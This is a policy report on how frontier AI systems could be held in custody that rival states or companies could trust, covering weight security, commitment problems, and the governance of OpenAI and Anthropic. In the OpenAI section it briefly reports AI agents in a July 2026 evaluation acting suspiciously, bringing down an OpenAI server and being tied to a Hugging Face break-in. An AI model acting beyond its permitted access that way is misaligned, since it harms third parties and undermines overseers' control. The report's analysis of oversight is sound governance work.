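# Custody of frontier AI systems that rival parties could trust

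## What custody of an AI system is and when a rival can trust it

Custody of an AI system means holding and controlling it on terms that limit what the holder may do with it. Other valuable things are commonly held this way. Banks keep share certificates for investors, trustees run estates for children, and some governments store their gold in other countries' vaults. Whoever hands over the asset gives up direct control in return for rules that bind the holder and some reason to think the holder will follow them. No settled arrangement of this kind exists for the most capable AI systems, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and run.

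Rivals have reasons to want custody they can trust. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe what a foreign government might fear from an American lead in AI: new weapons, devastating cyberattacks, skilful influence campaigns and, at the extreme, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way in every domain indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a government that believes in it may act on that belief, possibly by going to war. Competing companies, or a government and its domestic opponents, can have similar fears on a smaller scale. One possible answer is custody, in which somebody holds the system and the others have grounds to believe that the holder will not use it against them and that nobody will take it away.

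### The parts of the asset

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a custodian would need to secure them. But holding only the weights would leave other important assets outside the custodian's control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the strongest state attackers, also lists as critical assets the research and software that would let an adversary build a comparable model, the model's inputs (which an attacker could poison) and its outputs (from which a competitor could reconstruct the model's abilities).

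For the purposes of custody, the asset has these parts:

- the weights;
- the computing power to run them, meaning chips, data centres and electricity;
- the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights or approve the software that may touch them;
- the training methods, and the staff who know them;
- the authority to train the model further, change it, deploy it or shut it down.

Authority is easy to overlook because it isn't a physical object. A custodian could keep the weights perfectly secure while a board in another city decides what the model does. Different parties can also hold different parts of custody, and it matters who holds which. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls, distinguishes depending on a service that a foreign company operates from possessing a model that a country can run under its own control. If a country only depends on the service, the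 operator can end its access.

### Some terms from the law

In a trust, one person hands property to another, the trustee, who holds legal title to it but must use it for the benefit of somebody else, the beneficiary. The trustee owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another person or a stated purpose rather than for oneself. A custodian is a person or body that holds an asset on limited terms, often with no say over its use. In escrow, a narrower arrangement, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, as when a lawyer keeps a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through.

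All of this assumes a court where the beneficiary can sue a trustee who steals, and a state that will enforce the judgment. Hostile governments usually have no such court above them. Two companies do, but it belongs to the host state (the state where the custodian, the machines or the keys are located), which may itself be one of the parties that the others worry about.

### Misuse and seizure

Custody can fail in two ways. Misuse occurs when the custodian uses the asset outside the agreed terms. Seizure occurs when someone else takes control of the asset from the custodian in breach of those terms, whether by hacking, using an insider or sending soldiers.

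Protection against seizure, at least, can be rated on a five-level scale for the security of weights, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2024. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a company at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 is for the operations those states care about most. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below level 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent thief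 would keep the theft secret and the victim would still have its own copy of the weights.

A remedy for seizure can make misuse easier. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights on a network with no outside connections, inside enclaves that each occupy a single building, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. This is a sound defense against a foreign intelligence service, but it also means that very few people see what goes on inside, and those few work for the custodian. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of these people can ever be good enough or whether the government has to be involved. Some companies are already moving toward government involvement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting from the American intelligence services. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust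 the custodian would see a security team of former CIA officers as a reason not to.

Remedies for misuse, in turn, make theft easier. Foreign inspectors can catch a cheating custodian, but each of them is also a possible spy. Keeping a second copy of the model in another country ends the first custodian's monopoly but gives thieves another target. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a related Chinese scheme in which the state keeps the records that link an AI agent to the person behind it. For someone whose main fear is the state, that kind of escrow "concentrates exactly the capability the principal most fears". Splitting the key among several holders resists abuse better, but the state would in practice appoint the holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The same objection applies to protecting model weights with split keys if one government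 chooses the keyholders.

Some measures help against both thieves and rogue executives. For example, the draft standard requires two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. These measures are worth adopting first because nobody has to give anything up for them, though the two-person rule is a weak check on an executive if both approvers report to that executive.

### Trust that does not need goodwill

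In this report, rational trust means relying on incentives and abilities that a party can check, rather than on goodwill. A party can trust even an enemy in this sense. The rival asks what the custodian would gain and lose by cheating, and whether it could get away with it. The rival must be able to check the answers itself, because a lock that only the custodian has examined gives it little more assurance than the custodian's word.

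In international relations, a credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the party that made it. Patell and Guest divide these commitments into two kinds. A government can set up a penalty for itself if it breaks its word, or it can take a step that makes the forbidden act very hard or impossible. They call the second kind a foreclosure guarantee.

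The difference shows up in a small piece of arithmetic. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a holder is thinking about breaking the terms. Let q be the chance that the breach succeeds, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it fails, and V the value of keeping faith (income, reputation, continued cooperation). The holder breaks the terms if

qG − (1 − q)L > V

| Situation | q | G | L | qG − (1 − q)L | V | Result |
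|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 30 − 35 = −5 | 20 | Terms hold |
| The prize grows | 0.3 | 400 | 50 | 120 − 35 = 85 | 20 | Terms break |
| The breach gets harder | 0.1 | 400 | 50 | 40 − 45 = −5 | 20 | Terms hold |

The model is worth more in the second row than in the first, so the same penalty is no longer enough, even though people are no less honest.

The parties could instead raise the penalty, up to a point. With q at 0.3 and G at 400, L would have to rise from 50 to about 143. If G went to 4,000, L would have to be almost 1,700, and at some point the parties run out of penalties to threaten. Reducing the chance that cheating succeeds goes further. With L and V as in the table, the terms hold until G passes about 183 when q is 0.3, 650 when q is 0.1, and 6,950 when q is 0.01. The size of the prize stops mattering only when q is zero, so an arrangement that merely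 makes cheating difficult will need strengthening as the system improves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement of this sort, in which chips would refuse certain actions, such as a large new training run, unless several states had approved them.

The formula simplifies by treating the holder as a single calculating mind, which no company or government is. The holder also acts on its own estimate of q, which may differ from the true value. An overconfident custodian may attempt a breach that is bound to fail, and a safeguard kept secret from the custodian will not deter it.

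Patell and Guest's formal model gives a harsher result. They assume a state that has already gained a decisive advantage, so its breach cannot fail. In the formula above, q is then 1 and the penalty for failure drops out. Only a penalty that applies even to a successful breach works, and it must be at least as large as the gain. They also show that a government cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money up front, because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, so it would spend the same amount and wait.

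### What else the rival could do

Even if the custodian has the right incentives, the rival will join only if it prefers custody to racing to build its own system, stealing or sabotaging the other side's, or going to war before the other side gets too strong.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in racing: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of the AI. The danger of war raises an old puzzle about why states fight at all, since both would do better to settle on the terms that fighting would have produced. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 answer to AI. States hide their capabilities and resolve, and they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain after making it. Custody is an attempt to make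 such commitments binding, but it does little to stop states from hiding their capabilities and resolve.

Patell and Guest note that published assessments of a preventive war over AI range from quite likely to very unlikely. A rival might also decide that it can wait. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and a government that shares this view has little reason to accept restrictions in return for reassurance.

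### Power shifts and type shifts

A promise about AI has to hold after the AI arrives. A power shift is an increase in one party's power that makes breaking an earlier promise more rewarding or less risky. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to the same cause, which is large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power combined with states' inability to promise convincingly what they will do once they are stronger. Central banks face a milder, related problem when they are tempted to break a promise of low inflation after people have relied on it.

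AI makes the problem acute because every term in the inequality can move the wrong way at once. As the system improves, the gain rises, and so does the chance of success, since the holder can use the system to evade its own safeguards. Penalties shrink in relative terms because, as Patell and Guest point out, a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Keeping faith is also worth less if the holder no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

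The type shift problem is that intentions or leaders change after the promise. Elections bring in new presidents, boards fire chief executives, and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest also express this as a formula. Let p be the chance that a restrained holder turns aggressive by the time it has the power, c the rival's loss from fighting now, and V<sub>B</sub> the rival's loss if it waits and the holder turns on it. The rival's average loss from waiting is pV<sub>B</sub>, so it holds back only if p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 300 from betrayal (again, invented numbers), it can accept up to a 10 percent chance that the holder turns aggressive. If it would lose 3,000 from betrayal, it can accept only 1 percent, and few people would be 99 percent sure of a government's intentions two elections from now.

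*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) concludes that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Patell and Guest partly agree. They expect their measures to fall short of complete reassurance if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But they think real rivals will be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether it would use it. Reassurance then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level that would lead to war, and only until the rival expects to have caught up.

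Patell and Guest have the stronger argument, with one qualification. The objection is strongest against promises that rest on penalties, because penalties work by changing payoffs. It is weaker against arrangements that remove the option to break a promise, since these do not depend on who is in office or how tempted they are. However, a new leader may have the legal authority to remove the safeguard, in which case the arrangement still depends on the holder's promise to keep it.

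### Where the comparison with gold and uranium fails

Most of what people know about guarding dangerous or valuable things comes from guarding physical objects. AI differs from physical objects in four ways that matter for custody.

The holder or a thief can copy an AI system's weights unnoticed, because copying leaves the original file in place. Stolen gold is visibly missing, and inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the figure with last year's, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting". The work on verifying inference mentioned above aims to lengthen the time a covert copy takes from minutes and hours to days and years. Copying also undermines the usual remedy for a broken agreement, which is to return what was held, because a custodian that hands back the weights cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

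Nobody can use an AI model while it stays encrypted, unlike gold, which serves as a reserve while lying in a vault. Chips must work on decrypted weights to run the model, so the weights are exposed whenever anyone uses it. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of what is needed; makers of commercial chips, for instance, don't design against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses a tamper-resistant module that would store the weights and run the model internally, which could give states something to verify. The agenda acknowledges that this would not be a complete solution. A sealed module could still run forbidden tasks unless someone also controls the requests sent to it.

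Destroying a model's weights sets a company back by one training run if it keeps its staff, data and chips, much as destroying enriched uranium sets a weapons programme back by the time its centrifuges need to replace it. Outsiders can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A custodian that sells access to a model can therefore lose some of what makes it valuable, even if it never loses the weights.

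Unlike gold, which keeps its value for decades, a leading model may be surpassed within months. Researchers told CBS News, for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that China's use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is closing the gap with the United States. Custody of any one model therefore need not last for decades. But an agreement that names a particular model is close to worthless, because the holder can comply fully while training a successor, perhaps with the guarded model's help. The terms have to cover whoever has the authority to train models, even if that authority changes hands.

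### Models that outsiders do not know about

A rival can check only the systems it knows exist. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Outsiders sometimes learn about such models by accident. When OpenAI explained its part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it said the models involved included one already on the market "and an even more capable pre-release model", DW reported.

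Commercial pressure on companies to release their best models may also weaken. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a leading model's value to come from the research it does inside the company rather than from serving customers. Such a company could stop releasing its best models and still benefit greatly from them.

Secrecy of this kind is dangerous for everyone, including the holder. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that a fully visible build-up of military power does not cause preventive war, because the other side's threats deter the build-up before it begins. Preventive war requires uncertainty about the shift in power, and an AI company with undisclosed models creates plenty of uncertainty, whatever its intentions. Patell and Guest therefore ask for separate proof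 that the systems a rival knows about are safe for it and that there are no others. To prove the second, they suggest ruling out a secret data centre big enough to train a powerful model by tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country, which is much more intrusive than inspecting a vault.

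## How a charity's duties bound OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity in December 2015, and a charity still controls it. The law of trusts and charities has applied to one of the leading AI developers for eleven years, while the developer's value grew from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's history is therefore a good test of whether legal duties can remain binding through a large shift in power.

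### How the law guards an asset

Because a trustee holds title only for the beneficiary, the trustee's own creditors can't take the property if the trustee goes bankrupt. If the trustee hands it to someone else, the beneficiary can reclaim it unless the new holder bought it honestly and without knowing of the trust.

The trustee also owes a duty of loyalty, which bars conflicts of interest and private profit. The English case Keech v Sandford (1726) set the strict version. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. This rule would suit a suspicious rival because nobody has to prove that the trustee acted in bad faith.

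A charitable trust has a purpose instead of a named beneficiary. In California it requires an intention to create a trust, some property and a charitable purpose, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not.

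OpenAI's charity is a nonprofit corporation, a looser arrangement than a trust. The corporation owns its property outright, so its creditors can reach that property, but its directors' creditors cannot. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care, but corporate law generally lets a deal with a director's other business stand if it is fair, or if directors who know the facts and have no stake in the deal approve it. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects to several such deals, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Under the 1726 rule, a trustee with such a stake would have needed permission from a court or the beneficiaries to sign the contract.

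### Who may sue

A court can remove a trustee or director, order the repayment of profits, return property to the charity or block a planned transaction. It does so only if somebody with standing (the legal right to sue) asks. A guardian can sue on a child's behalf, but a charity's beneficiaries may be the public at large, and most legal systems don't let just any member of the public take a charity to court.

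A state's attorney general usually enforces a charity's duties. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964. That year the state's supreme court let others with a "special interest" sue, such as a charity's own trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. Later courts let donors sue too. In 2005, one allowed a suit by a foundation over a heart surgery professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles.

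Some remedies are open to fewer people. In a brief filed in Musk's case, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that California law lets only a director, a set number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. A former donor who left the board years ago does not qualify.

### Control of the business, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders agreed that a foundation would own whatever they built and use it "for the good of the world". By 2017 they had concluded that donations would not pay for the work. That November, Brockman wrote in his private files that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

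In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees would get capped returns. The District Court found that OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. After that, the charity could control those assets only through its power to choose who ran the subsidiary.

Microsoft put $1 billion into the subsidiary in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. As early as February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from "formal control".

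On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and did so. Its weakness was that building and running AI systems also requires staff and investors' money, and both could leave. No court will order a researcher to keep working for an employer, and a director who owes a duty to the mission can honestly conclude that giving in serves the mission better than losing the staff.

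### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions". But that spring, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. In late October 2025, Jennings and Bonta said they would not object to the revised plan, subject to conditions.

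The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft got 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to $26.8 billion in additional shares, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

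The Foundation's control comes from separate shares, called Class N, not from its 26 percent stake. These shares carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main powers, and each has a limit that a rival would notice.

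| Power | What the memorandum provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors | The same board may decide to give up the Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" |
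| Halting a model | The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests | The text names releases, and a company can use a model internally without releasing it |
| Changing control | The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents | The memorandum provides for notice and review, not a veto |

The limit on halting a model may be less serious than it looks, because the committee also oversees how the company develops models and can require other safety measures. The limit on changing control is serious, but an attorney general who disliked a proposal could use the 21 days to go to court, and the memorandum reserves all of the attorney general's rights.

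The company must also get the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares with the right to vote on directors. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

None of these duties bind Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work), whichever comes first. A rival that trusted the Foundation completely would still have to consider what Microsoft might do with those methods.

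### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that his gifts were made on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI answered that they were ordinary gifts for its general purposes. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. If there was a trust, she said, the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 she ruled that he could sue as a donor and that the dispute over the conditions had to go to trial.

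Most of Musk's 26 original claims were gone by the time the trial began. The judge had dismissed the claims he brought on the charity's behalf, for lack of standing. Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims too, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires returning it.

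Musk also changed his demands. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion for himself. In April, three weeks before the trial, he asked the court to return all improper gains to the charity, remove Altman from its board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted ongoing court supervision of future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI called this "exorbitant" and said it would displace the two attorneys general. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but it is hard to picture a federal judge ruling on each new model.

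On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he discovered the breach or should have, so his claim depended on not having known before August 2021. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023. The jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

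The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). She dismissed both claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Musk said he would appeal.

Deadlines for suing are justified because witnesses forget and people need to rely on settled arrangements. But they also favor a custodian that changes the terms gradually. Each change seems too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time their combined effect is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the early ones.

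### Whether the duties worked

The duties arguably worked. An ordinary company could have reorganized with only its owners' approval, but OpenAI had to negotiate with two state officials for a year, and it dropped the part of its plan that mattered most to them. The charity also became rich, having started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

The safety committee has also used its powers. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that it had formally asked for model delays twice and had met no pushback, according to a compliance review by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). This partly answers the critic Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is another counterexample, though not an encouraging one.

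The opposing case is that OpenAI renegotiated the terms once the asset became valuable. Under the 2019 structure, investors' profits were capped at a total "north of $250 billion", and the charity shared in what was left after that. As a simplification, assume the cap was exactly $250 billion and the charity would have received everything above it. On a total profit of R billion dollars, the charity would then get R − 250 under the old terms and 0.26R from a 26 percent stake. The old terms would therefore be better for the charity if total profit exceeded about $338 billion.

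| Total profit ($ billion) | Charity's share, old terms | Charity's share, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 338 | 88 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,300 |

The real caps were more complicated, and money now is worth more to a charity than a claim on distant profits. But the new terms are worse for the charity in the scenario the founders worried about, where AI becomes enormously powerful and makes its owners enormously rich.

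Day-to-day oversight also looks thin. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company also run it. The settlement required one more independent director besides Kolter within a year, and the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Anthropic, by contrast, gives a separate purpose trust the power to appoint most of its directors. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the safety committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff. At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

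The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this arrangement. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI fixed it and was running cyber tests again three days later. The safety committee can halt a model only if it knows about a problem, and OpenAI has not made public whether anyone told the committee in time.

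On the whole, the duties protected the charity's wealth better than its control of the company. Officials reviewing a deal like this ask whether the charity gets fair value for what it gives up, and Jennings hired a financial adviser to help assess that. A fair price does not help a rival that relies on the charity to restrain the company. Such a rival wants the original terms to stay in force, but charity law lets the people in charge of the charity change them if they can persuade the attorney general or a court.

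OpenAI took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, as Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported. The Foundation still held its Class N shares when critics reviewed the settlement that autumn, but a public offering would bring in many more shareholders with a reason to want those shares eliminated.

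### What a rival could enforce

A foreign government could enforce almost none of these duties. Its citizens are among the charity's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", but in Delaware the attorney general represents them. The government could write to the attorneys general, as the Californian petitioners did, and hope that they would act, but they are state officials with their own voters to consider. Bonta signed the memorandum "on behalf of the People of California", and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in that state.

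The memorandum applies only to its parties, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. The contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval isn't public, and neither is what OpenAI tells the attorneys general in their regular meetings. A foreign government therefore couldn't even check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises.

A competitor is in much the same position. Musk runs a rival AI business, but he was able to sue because he had been a donor. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI also argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, but the jury never reached that defense. Other competitors that sued could face the same argument.

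Musk's case suggests that a rival could make a gift on written conditions, such as a ban on military use or a right to inspect, and so acquire a donor's standing to enforce them. The donor in the Los Angeles case also specified that its money would move to another medical school if the university broke the terms. A similar transfer wouldn't work for model weights, because the first holder could keep a copy. The rival would also depend on the host state's courts, where Musk, despite his enormous resources, spent 21 months without getting a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

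## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, elects four of the seven directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The trustees do not sit on the board or own shares in the company. This arrangement separates oversight from management more than at OpenAI, where most of the people who oversee the company also run it.

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in all. A new charter gave the founders a narrow majority in ordinary shareholder votes for as long as enough of them stay involved. The trust kept its four seats but now shares power with founders, employees and public shareholders.

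### A company with a purpose, and a trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's purpose, which is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

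The duty to balance is loose, because Delaware law protects directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. That covers most decisions about releasing a model. But it is much easier to sue over this duty than over a charity's. Shareholders of a listed benefit corporation can sue to enforce it if together they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on November 20, that came to about 22,500 shares. Musk could sue OpenAI only because he had once been a donor, whereas a competitor of Anthropic could gain the right to sue by buying shares, although winning the suit would be harder than bringing it.

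The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. English judges traditionally refused to recognize such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, because nobody could sue a trustee who ignored it. Delaware allows them and lets the trust's founding document name enforcers, who can take the trustees to court. At Anthropic, the enforcers include the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to a legal account quoted in the critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. This is an odd choice, because the trust exists to restrain the company and its investors.

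### Five classes of share

The trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T. Under the original plan, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes, these shares would elect one director out of five, then two, then three. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four out of seven, reports Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus. The full set of classes now looks like this:

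| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
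| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders win it whenever they agree. If most of them can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A voters, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no such expiry.

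Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but the founders will keep this majority because the single Class F share carries the same 50.1 percent regardless. They may even keep the votes of some donated stock. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the documents filed with the prospectus. The proxies let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares that charities hold.

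Employees hold Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. The board's nominating and governance committee can put some of the trust's choices of director to a vote of these employees, and Zinner notes an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. The trust needs all four seats for a majority of the seven directors. If the employees rejected its candidate for the fourth seat, the trust would have to find one they would accept or leave the seat empty.

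Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and another co-founder, sits on that committee. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors there. But Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most of the board, as Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refer the trust's choices to the staff.

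Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, but their holders have influence through computing and funding. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and several of its suppliers also finance it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, the trustees control none of the computing power, which is part of the asset.

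### The trustees

The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must notify the nominating committee beforehand, and Anthropic describes the selection as happening "in consultation with" the company. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Of the five positions, four had occupants when the company filed its final prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
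- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington;
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined the trust in July 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026.

The fifth position became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

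The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, examines the charter as it stood before the offering and gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Requiring notice of a model transfer is unusual in corporate law and would be useful in any scheme of custody, since it covers the weights. The requirement does not necessarily cover an ordinary release, in which customers pay to use a model that stays on machines under the company's control.

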